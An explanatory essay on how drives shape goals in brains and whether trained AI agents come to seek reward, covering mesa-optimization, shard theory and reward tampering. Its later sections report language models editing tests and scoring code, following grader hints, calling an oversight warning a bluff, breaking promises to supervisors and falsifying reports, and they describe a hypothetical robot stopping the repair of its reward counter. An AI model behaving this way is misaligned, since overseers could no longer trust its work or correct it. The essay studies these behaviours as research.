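In primates, a ventral (lower) circuit made up of the amygdala, ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum has substantial connections with the hypothalamus. A dorsal (upper) circuit, made up of parts of the parietal and frontal cortex and the dorsal striatum, has very few. One proposal is that the ventral circuit identifies goals and the dorsal circuit works out how to achieve them. Drives would then affect the choice of goals fairly directly but have little direct effect on planning. The wiring is consistent with this proposal but does not prove it.

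Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, describe three loops between cortex and striatum. A ventral loop selects a goal and keeps the animal engaged with it, a second loop does the same for strategies, and a third for individual actions. For the walker, the goal might be having bread tonight, the strategy taking the short cut, and the action stepping off the kerb. In *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, the ventral part of the basal ganglia also selects goals, and the prefrontal cortex represents the outcomes.

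Damage to these loops mostly has the expected effects. Rats need activity in the ventral striatum to start pursuing a goal and to resume after a break. When researchers inactivate the dorsomedial striatum, in the second loop, rats have trouble switching strategies or reversing a learned rule. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, in the third loop, disrupts the order of the small movements that make up an action.

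Juechems and Summerfield describe an intact orbitofrontal cortex, the region just above the eyes, as critical for goal-driven behaviour. When researchers switched off part of this region in Costa's rats, the rats could no longer use a link to food that they had inferred. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex causes failures to persist with a task. That is odd, because Holton and colleagues found more activity there when people abandoned a goal, and think the region helps people stay flexible. Perhaps the anterior cingulate compares the current situation with the goal, and people need that comparison both to persist and to know when to stop.

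Koszeghy and Passecker quote a report on two patients who were receiving stimulation of the ventral striatum for depression. Within a minute of the stimulation starting, one remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral. He planned to visit it, and did so the day after the operation. The other said that she would like to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime twelve years before. Neither had noticed any change in mood.

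The idea of Cologne Cathedral must have come from the patient's memory, not from genes, and the stimulation apparently turned an idle thought into a plan. These are two anecdotes, and people recovering from surgery may well make such plans without stimulation. But both cases fit the view that an active goal is a state of a whole loop, in which the cortex represents the outcome and the striatum makes that outcome influence behaviour. If that view is right, the goal is not located solely in the cortex or solely below it.

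### A hunger strike, a vow and a theorem

A goal's location in the brain is weak evidence of where the goal came from. Some human projects are a harder test than a trip to the bakery for the claims that wants begin with innate rewards (origin), match what the drives specify (content), and disappear when the drives do (dependence).

A prisoner refuses food to protest the treatment of other prisoners. The content claim fails here, because hunger pushes the prisoner to eat and no drive can represent a prison or a protest. The origin claim could still be true, because the prisoner may want the others' respect or may suffer at the thought of their suffering, and both feelings could have begun with social drives. The strike does not depend on hunger, since a pill that removed hunger would make it easier to continue.

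It is harder to tell whether the prisoner's refusal to eat depends on social drives. Suppose the guards move the prisoner to a solitary cell and truthfully say that nobody outside has heard of the protest. Some people would then eat. Someone who still refused might be imagining what a dead friend would think, and in Byrnes's account such a thought can bring a real reward.

Lifelong celibacy is even harder to reconcile with the content claim, since people with a drive toward it would tend not to pass that drive on. A nun's vow of celibacy gets its content from religious teaching. At eighty, when the sex drive it opposed has faded, she may still value having kept the vow. But if she stops believing in God at forty, she may leave the convent within a year, even though her drives haven't changed. Her wish to keep the vow depended on a belief, which the dependence claim leaves out. It may also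 have depended on a drive.

Finally, a mathematician spends six years on a theorem about prime numbers that perhaps thirty people would understand. Curiosity may have started the project. According to Molinaro and Collins, monkeys will spend long periods solving puzzles for no outside reward, so it is plausible that curiosity is an innate drive. Progress itself may keep the mathematician going from day to day, as in O'Reilly and colleagues' model.

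Then a rival publishes a proof. The mathematician will enjoy reading it if they mainly wanted to know the answer, and will be miserable if they wanted fame. But some people would put the paper away unread and keep working on the problem. Neither curiosity nor hope of credit explains that very well. They seem to want to reach the goal because they set it.

### What would refute "ultimately"

Byrnes could answer that these people enjoy mastering difficult things, and that this enjoyment is innate too. He holds that all human motives come ultimately from the steering subsystem, and a defender of this view can always explain a want by naming a drive that might have started it and a history of learning that might have led from one to the other. Nobody can rerun a person's life to check the explanation. If the theory fits fasting and feasting equally well, it doesn't predict which one a person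 will choose.

It may also explain less than it seems to. All of a household's spending comes from its income, but knowing the income doesn't tell you whether the family bought a piano. Similarly, knowing where a person's goals ultimately come from may not tell you which goals they have.

However, the claim does rule out prediction and reasoning creating a want without help from reward. An animal that grew up with a working cortex and striatum but no reward signals from the hypothalamus or brainstem, and still came to pursue things, would refute it. That experiment is impractical because the animal also needs its brainstem to breathe. Researchers could instead silence the neurons for a single drive from birth and see whether the wants they attribute to that drive still develop. But mice that lose their AgRP neurons soon after birth still eat almost normally, and nobody concludes from this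 that eating has no innate basis. A defender of the claim could likewise argue that any other want that survived still had an innate basis.

Repetition might provide a better test of whether an animal can acquire a goal without a reward. Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal that reinforces an action regardless of its value, but the signal only made mice more likely to repeat a response to a sound. An animal would have acquired a goal this way if repetition alone led it to pursue an outcome flexibly, finding a new route when the usual one was blocked.

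A defender could also use studies of cell types and their effects to list the drives before looking at what people want. Any want that could not have been learned through a drive on the list would then count against the theory. Without such a list, the claim that all wants ultimately come from drives is best treated as a working assumption. It gives researchers a reason to look for circuits, and they can test each proposed circuit even if they can't test the general claim.

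Byrnes thinks a value can persist after it stops serving the purpose that first made it attractive. His example is his own wish to act with integrity, which he traces to social drives and his past situations. He now feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he is certain he won't get caught. But he also argues, against Millidge's theory of empathy, that learning soon removes a value that reward never confirms. By that argument, integrity in private should fade too, unless something keeps rewarding it. Approval Reward might do so if imagining the good opinion of others is enough. In that case, Byrnes's theory does imply the weaker form of the dependence claim, that every want needs present support from some drive.

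He explains endorsed values similarly. People's ordinary desires come from many drives, while their desires about which desires to have come disproportionately from the drive for social status, which would explain why endorsed values seem simpler and more coherent. The walker enjoys the thought of being someone who eats little sugar but does not enjoy walking past a cinnamon bun. The explanation works well for resolutions that other people would admire. It is less convincing for someone who reaches an unpopular moral view by argument and loses friends over it, unless the theory again relies on an imagined audience.

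### Values learned through language and culture

Millidge thinks drives explain much less about what adults value. In his view, adult values are mostly abstract concepts, such as justice, that people learn through language from their culture. Societies developed these concepts over a long time, partly because large groups cannot hold together without them. The cortex learns what "justice" means much as it learns other concepts, mainly by prediction, and the concept becomes attractive through its associations with things that are already good or bad. Drives are the basis of these associations and affect which values spread, but they supply little of the content of those values.

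People gain status by living up to whatever those around them value, so the drive for status can lead someone to become a monk in one place and a trader in another. Children also learn goals by watching others. They can work out what an adult is trying to do and adopt that goal without copying every step. Molinaro and Collins report that sharing a T-shirt colour with someone is often enough to make a child adopt that person's goals.

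Byrnes replies that copying needs a motive. A child might be able to predict what the adults around them will praise and still not care. Similarly, someone can understand a rival's religion thoroughly without feeling drawn to it. (For a language model, by contrast, predicting what a person would write and writing it are much the same operation.) According to Byrnes, people copy those they admire because a drive called Approval Reward makes it rewarding. Sharing those people's tastes and principles is one way to be liked by them.

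The research on children fits this reply, since familiarity, cultural similarity and power all affect whose goals people adopt. But it also fits an explanation that needs no social drive. Molinaro and Collins treat other people's choices as an easy way to judge which goals are attainable and worth the effort, and someone who resembles the child may be a better guide. An experimenter could test between the two explanations by showing children an admired adult who often chooses badly and a disliked adult who chooses well. Children who copy others for information should follow the disliked adult. This test would work for a goal such as winning a game, but it's unclear what choosing well would mean for a value such as modesty.

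The two positions overlap. Millidge agrees that innate rewards significantly shape adult values and calls the question a matter of degree, while Byrnes agrees that the concepts are learned. The twin studies that Miller cites also limit how much culture can explain. Culture may also not serve people's interests. One reader objected to Millidge that the values people put into words may partly be those that spread well, and that such values can redirect an older feeling, such as compassion, towards spreading them further.

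Byrnes has the better argument about where values come from, because Millidge's account still depends on drives to make any concept attractive in the first place. It is less clear how adults keep their values. A long-term study could look at people who adopted a value from someone they admired and later lost all respect for that person. Many would presumably have found other people to admire who share the value, and the study would have to separate them from those who had not. If people who had found no one else usually kept the value too, language and habit could be maintaining it without the admiration that first made it attractive.

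## Which stage in the making of a human corresponds to training an AI

Byrnes studies the hypothalamus because he expects engineers to build AI systems that learn much as people do. If human wants grow out of innate drives, the wants of such a system should grow out of whatever replaces those drives. That conclusion depends on several separate claims.

### From innate drives to reward functions

The argument runs as follows, with an objection after each step:

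1. *A general-purpose learner in the brain acquires most of a person's competence during life.* But the cortex has some organisation before it has any experience, and twin studies suggest that genes keep influencing people's values into adulthood.
2. *A separate, simpler source supplies the learner's rewards.* The evidence is good for hunger, thirst and salt, but nobody has found the circuits for sympathy or approval. Nor is the source fully separate, since the cortex influences the dopamine signal.
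3. *What the person comes to want depends on that source together with experience.* This doesn't say how much each contributes. If Millidge is right, culture supplies most of the content of adult values.
4. *An agent trained by reinforcement learning has the same arrangement.* But brains keep learning from reward, while developers usually freeze a network's weights before people use it. A language model also learns a great deal from predicting human text before it receives any reward.
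5. *The agent's goals therefore depend on the reward function that its designers write, and will not be human by default.* But designers could try to copy human drives, or train a grader on people's judgments.

The words "by default" depend on a prediction about which drives programmers will put into an AI built like a brain. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes predicts that they will include curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human speech, because the AI may not become intelligent without them. He expects programmers to leave out sympathy and guilt, because nobody knows how the brain produces these and an AI can be clever without them. He also expects programmers to invent new drives, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance. That reward would be easy to write and would work well until the AI became capable enough to raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking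 into the bank.

Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence doesn't require ordinary social drives is that some intelligent people lack them. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who could carry out elaborate plans and correctly explain what honour or justice required, but did not care about either. He thinks even these people have some social instincts, so the example shows that intelligence is compatible with very different social drives, but not that it is possible without any.

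This argument compares training an AI to what happens in a person's lifetime. An older and more pessimistic argument compares it to evolution.

### Evolution as the training run

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the process that trains a network a base optimizer. The base objective is the criterion this process uses to select a network. Sometimes the trained network itself searches for plans that score well by some internal standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its standard the mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ because training selects a network for its behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour.

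Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things will earn the same reward during training. In a new maze with blue doors and red boxes, the trained agent may navigate expertly to a box. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach.

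In the biological version, natural selection is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. The base objective is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, including those it shares with relatives. People care about food, company and sex, all of which helped their ancestors leave descendants. But people rarely care how common their gene variants become, and some decide not to have children.

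Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect such substitutes. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. It is much easier to build a child who dislikes pain. Similarly, a network whose training rewards something hard to calculate could more easily learn a substitute. However, they call the comparison with evolution only an "evocative analogy", useful mainly for explaining the concepts and showing that a mismatch can occur.

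Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would lead to human extinction, rely more heavily on the comparison between AI training and natural selection. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that people who develop AI play the role of natural selection, not of engineers. Squirrels bury nuts because they have an urge to, probably without knowing that the nuts will feed them in winter. Natural selection could produce that urge far more easily than it could produce a squirrel that planned for the winter in order to breed in spring.

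Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its score, also tends to find whatever most easily improves behaviour. Their example is chatbot flattery. If training rewards replies that users approve of, the goals "help the user" and "get the user to say you helped" fit the data equally well. They take this flattery as a sign that models have learned to seek approval.

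### Lifetime learning as the training run

Byrnes matches the stages differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares evolution to the engineers, the genome to the code they write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained agent.

This is partly a forecast about how people will build advanced AI. Evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm by blind search, but engineers invented nearly all the learning algorithms they use. Byrnes argues that automated search is best for finding programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, and their principles are fairly simple. He therefore expects people to design the learning algorithm, write a reward function for it and produce the rest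 of the system by training.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* compares the speeds of evolution and learning in the brain. If a brain makes just two updates a second, it makes more than 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In that time, natural selection makes one small change to the mix of genes in the population. A developer copying this arrangement would train a network for billions of steps, delete it, slightly change the code and start again. Yudkowsky and Soares describe further differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book.

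| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | Connections in one brain | The weights of one network |
| Signal | How many descendants organisms leave | Rewards and prediction errors | A score that the developers chose |
| How often | Once a generation | At least twice a second, on Pope's cautious assumption | After each batch of training data |
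| Information passed on | A handful of bits per generation | Far more, but most of it is lost at death | Far more, and developers can copy all of it |

The human genome is also small. It has about 3 billion bases, each of which takes two bits to record because there are four possible chemical letters. The genome therefore fits into about 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much.

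On all four measures, training a network is more like a lifetime of learning than like evolution. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says evolution influenced what people want in two steps, by shaping innate drives that then shaped their wants. Programmers can write the reward function themselves, which leaves one step, from the reward function to what the AI wants. Byrnes thinks one step is probably better than two, but he still expects disaster by default because nobody knows what reward function to write.

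In one respect, training a current language model is more like evolution than like learning during a person's life. A person's genome stays almost the same while the person learns, and the weights of a model in use stay fixed while it adopts new goals from its context.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent is very different from natural selection, but don't find this reassuring. They suggest that people sometimes value honesty for its own sake because a small genome couldn't encode complete instructions for lying, so the simplest way to make an animal that seemed like a good friend was to make one that was. Gradient descent can store a huge number of patterns, so such shortcuts are less necessary, and a network could learn to seem friendly without being friendly.

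This is speculative, since biologists don't yet agree on how honesty and friendship evolved, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. But it does show that passing more information to a network isn't enough to give it the intended goals. The information must also distinguish the intended goal from others that would earn the same score.

### Sweet foods and contraception

In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares uses the example of food to argue that developers don't get what they train for. He says a liking for sweet and fatty foods led people's ancestors to eat healthily, until their descendants invented fast food and Oreos. New technology turned a small difference between what people wanted and what was good for them into a large one. If evolution corresponds to training, the example suggests that an AI may behave well in training because of an aim that leads it to behave badly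 once it has more options.

If AI training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, then a child who learns to want ice cream has learned successfully. The child eats it, inborn circuits make the sugar rewarding, and the child comes to want it. Pope treats ancient and modern people as separate training runs of the same kind of learner in different surroundings. On this view, modern people were not trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. The problem is that the reward function still rewards sugar where sugar is plentiful. A developer should therefore check what the reward function rewards, and if an agent learns to want something unintended, change the function and train the agent again.

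The lifetime comparison makes the problem easier to describe, but not necessarily easier to solve. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that a correction after the event is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function. A developer also can't easily list every equivalent of ice cream in advance.

Contraception seems to be stronger evidence for the pessimistic view, because people who use it usually understand how reproduction works and choose not to pursue genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible example of behaviour that serves people's own objectives but serves evolution's very poorly. By analogy, an AI could understand perfectly what its developers wanted without sharing their goals.

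On the lifetime reading, a couple who use contraception have not departed from their own training signal. Their drives reward sex and affection, but none rewards making more copies of their genes. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* makes a similar observation, describing our ancestors' reward signals as events that reliably correlated with reproduction. Contraception broke that correlation, and natural selection has had only a few generations to respond since reliable contraceptives became common, while each person's brain has been learning continuously.

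People sometimes act against their own reward signal too. Byrnes's example is someone who avoids an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be highly rewarding, but the person judges the idea of taking it by values they learned earlier, so they never get the reward that would change those values. The lifetime comparison therefore doesn't imply that a trained agent will want exactly what its reward function rewards, or want reward itself.

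Evolution may also have had no way to make humans pursue genetic fitness. According to Hubinger and colleagues, early humans could not have worked out that DNA existed from anything they saw or heard. The genome would have had to supply both the idea of genetic fitness and the desire for it, and Turner's argument that the genome cannot locate learned concepts suggests that it could supply neither. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no set of genes could reliably give every adult such an abstract goal in every environment, so evolution's failure to do so is very weak evidence about AI training. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about human welfare, so training could in principle attach its aims to that concept. This is a better answer to the argument from contraception than to the example of the red doors, because a network can have both concepts, "door"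 and "red", and still learn to pursue the wrong one.

Some writers deny that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of human genes, by which humans are doing extremely well. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that natural selection spreads traits, not molecules. If it favoured copies of DNA for their own sake, animals would fill their cells with spare genomes, which would take very few resources. Many people do want descendants who resemble them, so the essay considers them partly aligned with evolution.

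Soares replies in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that caring about children is not the same as maximising fitness, and that the best outcomes by any measure are often at extremes. A person who cares about their children and a person who maximises copies of their genes might behave alike in a village, but with unlimited power they would probably build very different worlds. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* observed that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. Whether evolution succeeded depends on how much deviation from its goal one is willing to accept, and for a very powerful AI the acceptable deviation may be small.

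*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that direct evidence about AI has made the comparison unnecessary. Someone who has reports from the front shouldn't estimate a war's casualties from the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million. In the case of AI, researchers can now train networks, put them in new situations and see what they pursue. These experiments deserve more weight than either biological comparison, though they can't show directly how systems much more capable than today's would behave.

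### A cortex without drives

Jeff Hawkins, who studies the neocortex in the hope of building AI on the same principles, also divides the brain into a part that learns and an older part that supplies drives. But he concludes that AI modelled on the neocortex would not be dangerous. According to Byrnes's *Two subsystems*, Hawkins argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world that has "no goals or values" of its own and, like a map on a table, does nothing by itself. He attributes greed and self-preservation to the old brain, which he does not plan to copy.

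Byrnes accepts that a cortex alone would be safe, but replies that nobody intends to build only that. Like a map, a cortex alone wouldn't run a company or invent a solar cell. To build an agent that does, developers must connect the learner to some source of reward, and the agent's safety depends on what that source rewards. According to Byrnes, Hawkins expects future AI to have such a source but says little about how to design it.

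The reply is convincing for agents, but it doesn't cover every useful system, since a model that only predicts text or the weather can be useful without receiving any reward. Hawkins's conclusion is more plausible for such a model, as long as nobody later trains it to pursue outcomes.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a view of current AI close to Hawkins's. It says that AI systems have preferences acquired from text and human feedback, but no inherent values and no inner drive to maintain themselves. That may be true, but an agent can have a reason to preserve itself without a drive to do so. Byrnes makes a similar point about curiosity. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information even if it has no curiosity drive, because information helps with the work. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off before it finished. AI safety researchers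 call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful.

Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains*. Hawkins writes that "we" are the intelligent model in the neocortex, that we can imagine a better future, and that the old brain could ruin it. But a model with no goals would not prefer a better future to a ruined one. Byrnes argues that the hope for a better future ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, as hunger does.

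## Whether a trained agent comes to want its reward

Reward trains a learner to pursue things, but the learner may never pursue the reward itself. A child can learn to want ice cream without knowing that a signal in the brain taught them to want it. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin. If the robot wants points, it has a reason to take control of the device that counts them, whereas a robot that wants a tidy room will leave the device alone.

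### Teaching signal or target

Standard reinforcement learning treats reward both as a signal that corrects the agent's estimates and as the target that an ideal agent maximises. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that it is hard to find anything in people that fits both roles. The signal should be simple enough for inborn circuits to produce, but the target should be something people value for its own sake, such as their children's happiness. If the signal is also the target, people love their children only as a means of activating those circuits, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that activates them directly. If reward is instead whatever goals a person has acquired, it can't explain how they acquired them, which is the circularity that Juechems and Summerfield ran into.

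In de Font-Reaulx's own theory, a reward signal is evidence of how good something is, much as light on the retina is evidence of how far away something is. The brain uses the light to estimate a fact about the object, not about the light. Other evidence can also change the brain's estimate of how good something is. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less without taking a bite. On this view, a rational agent would not manufacture its own reward, because doing so would only mislead it about the thing it cares about.

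The theory defines "basic value" only by its role in motivation, which leaves it largely unclear what basic value is. The theory also works only if the signals are right on average. If healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar, the agent's estimates never become accurate. An AI system whose grader has a consistent flaw would have the same problem, and it couldn't detect the flaw from its rewards.

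### How a reward changes a policy

Policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that developers commonly use for reinforcement fine-tuning, show how reward can teach without being a target. In the simplest version, the agent takes an action, receives a reward, and the algorithm changes the weights:

θ ← θ + αR∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the weights, α is the learning rate and R is the reward that followed. The term π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave action a in situation s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would increase the logarithm of that probability fastest.

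Suppose the robot finds a dirty paper cup and either bins it or ignores it. It has a single weight, and the probability of binning is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). For this policy, the gradient after binning is 1 − p. If θ starts at 0, p is 50%. With α at 1, binning the cup once has these effects:

| Reward | Change in θ | New probability of binning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 73% |
| 1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
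| −1 | −0.5 | 38% |

The reward determines the size and direction of each update to the policy. It is not an input to the policy, and the robot doesn't have to predict it or have any concept of it. Over many trials the updates tend to increase the average reward, so it is fair to say that training optimises reward. But the robot might bin the cup because the cup is rubbish, because binning leads to points, or because it puts away whatever it finds in the blue room where it was trained. All three reasons lead to the same action and reward.

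If the robot chooses between two ways of behaving, with average rewards R₁ and R₂, the average change in θ is:

αp(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

Here p is the probability of the first action. If p is zero, the policy doesn't change, however large R₁ is. A switch that would give the robot 1,000 points has no effect on its policy if the robot never touches it.

### Habits of wanting

Pope and Turner's shard theory applies this reasoning to people. In the main example, a baby drinks some juice, and the sweetness reinforces whatever the baby was thinking and doing just before. The baby first learns to grab a pouch within reach, then to crawl towards one, and later to work out where one might be. These habits make up a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations and favours plans that lead to juice. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible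 AI, gives a social example. A friend's smile activates someone's reward system and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. The resulting shard makes the person more likely to spend time with that friend when the friend is nearby.

Neither the baby nor the friend has to value reward itself. Turner argues that most trained agents won't value it, at least as a primary motive. If training has repeatedly strengthened thoughts about rubbish, the robot will judge new plans by how they would affect the rubbish. Suppose it discovers that a button produces its reward. It can predict that pressing the button would make it want to press again, and that a robot devoted to a button would stop tidying. An agent that cares about tidy rooms therefore has a reason not to press it.

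Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. This shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are more likely. Turner still expects capable agents to care about reward a little, as people do. Turner thinks most people, if offered either a pizza that gives no pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry.

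### Planning for reward

Critics of shard theory argue that it describes habits well but leaves out much of what makes people capable. For important decisions, people imagine several outcomes and compare how good each would be. An agent that makes these comparisons by predicting reward, and that understands where its reward comes from, could choose to tamper with that source even if no one had rewarded it for tampering before.

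Suppose the robot bins one item every four minutes. It could instead spend 20 minutes rewiring the counter, which would then award a point every minute.

| Time the robot plans for | Points from tidying | Points from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 0 |
| 100 minutes | 25 | 80 |

Beyond about 27 minutes, tampering gives more points. The robot would also have a reason to stop anyone from repairing the counter, since a repair would end the points it gets from tampering.

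This argument depends on what the robot predicts when it evaluates a plan. If it predicts the counter's readings, it will prefer to tamper. If it uses a value estimate learned from tidy and untidy rooms, it may score tampering low, because tampering leaves the room messy and messy rooms have always earned few points. The ability to plan is therefore not enough to make a robot tamper. Turner accepts that AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect planner that maximises reward, would take over its reward channel, but does not expect the same of a program that searches ahead using a learned evaluation.

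The critics' best reply is that only its errors keep such an evaluation from favoring a rewired counter. The evaluation is supposed to predict reward, and a messy room with a rewired counter really would produce a lot of reward. As the robot gets better at predicting reward in unfamiliar situations, its evaluation should come closer to predicting what the counter will show. Turner would answer that an agent that already cares about tidy rooms can use accurate reward predictions without basing its choices on them, just as a person can know that a drug is pleasant without wanting it.

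### Brain stimulation and heroin

In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would press a lever to receive electrical current there. In such experiments, some rats pressed until they were exhausted and ignored food even when they were starving. Many of the brain areas where stimulation has this effect are connected to the dopamine system.

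The policy update would produce much the same behaviour in an animal with no concept of reward, even though these rats seem to want reward itself. When the rat presses the lever, a strong signal follows and makes it more likely to press again. The experimenters had also solved the exploration problem by implanting the electrode and putting a lever within reach. It would be better evidence of reward-seeking if a rat that had never felt the current worked out what the lever would do and went looking for it.

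People can avoid heroin much as Turner's robot leaves the button alone. Most adults have heard that heroin is intensely rewarding, and most never look for any. Like the person in Byrnes's example, someone may refuse it because they foresee becoming addicted. If they did become addicted, they would want heroin, though their inborn reward circuits might still respond to much the same things. An observer therefore couldn't tell from a description of those circuits whether the person wanted heroin.

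However, the refusal also fits the opposing account. A person who thinks about heroin also imagines withdrawal, debt and the loss of friends, all of which have a low predicted reward. They may be planning for reward and have correctly concluded that heroin would bring less of it in the end. Offering a drug with no side effects and a guaranteed supply for life could separate the two accounts. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a simulation that would give its user any pleasant experiences they liked, is a thought experiment of this kind. Many people say they would refuse to enter, which favours the view that they value things other than reward. But people do not always predict their own choices well, and someone who refuses may not fully believe that the machine would keep working. Some people also organise their lives around pleasure.

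Addiction shows that knowing a reward is misleading may not protect a person from it. In de Font-Reaulx's theory, a person can discount a false reward signal as they would an optical illusion. Craving does resemble an illusion in that it can persist despite what the person knows, just as two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But repeated drug use can make a craving stronger, because the drug keeps training the brain even when the person knows the reward is misleading, whereas an illusion doesn't become more convincing each time a person looks at it.

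### When each prediction should hold

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of agent in mind. Turner's original argument was about policy-gradient methods without explicit planning, while the critics are thinking of future systems that plan much as people do. Several conditions should make an agent more or less likely to come to want its reward.

| | Favours learned goals such as tidy rooms | Favours pursuit of reward |
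|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent repeats what worked, or judges plans by learned values of outcomes | The agent judges plans by the reward it predicts |
| Knowledge | It has no concept of its reward process | It can work out what the grader checks |
| Exploration | It never tries tampering or reasoning about reward during training | It sometimes tries them and scores higher |
| Range of tasks | The tasks have a common aim | The tasks have little in common except that something scores them |

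A language model starts reinforcement fine-tuning with unusual knowledge of the process, because it read about reward models, graders and tests during pretraining. *Demand characteristics* compares it to a volunteer who has read the psychologist's papers before the experiment. In this account, the model starts with no interest in reward, but if it sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward, it may score higher, and training then makes this reasoning more common. The reasoning gives an advantage only when the grading criteria differ from the task, for example when the grader rewards confident answers instead of correct ones.

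The size of the policy update could depend heavily on how often the model already reasons about the grader when training starts. Suppose answers that involve this reasoning receive an average reward of 0.9 and other answers receive 0.8. If the model reasons this way in one answer out of ten, the average change in θ is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009, times the learning rate. If it does so in one answer out of 10,000, the change is about 900 times smaller. By making such reasoning more common, pretraining can therefore turn a very unlikely route to reward-seeking into a plausible one. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original argument had not taken this into account.

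Some preliminary evidence suggests that knowledge plays a role. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat for reward but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated either more or less often, depending on which documents they were trained on. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace invented figures like the 0.9 and 0.8 above.

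### Tests of score-seeking in language models

Language models often cheat on tasks with automatic scoring. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that evaluators at the research organisation METR saw models raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. This behaviour, called reward hacking, doesn't show that a model wants the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark every difficult test as one to skip. The model could do this without reasoning about reward, just as a rat could press a lever without such reasoning.

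A model's written reasoning is only limited evidence of whether it wants its reward. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, but these rationales often presented the cheat as legitimate problem-solving. A model may also pursue a score without writing anything about it.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test. A prompt tells the model to produce one kind of number, odd or even, but a hint elsewhere in the prompt indicates that the other kind will earn a reward. The researchers gave the test to versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, from early and late in a stage of reinforcement learning aimed only at improving its abilities. The late version followed the hint more often. It also followed hints about a "score" or "grade", but not ones that called the number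 a cost or a loss, so it was not simply obeying any odd detail in the prompt. It decoded and followed the hint even when the researchers wrote it in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable. It still followed the hint some of the time when the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning, and it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

A model might follow such a hint because it treats the prompt as a puzzle. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs before the test. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated it as true. They then trained two copies of the same model on opposite accounts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership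 wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using the tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
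|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents showed that the late version's dishonesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. They did not make an honest model dishonest, since it had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of them. A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, produced a similar pattern.

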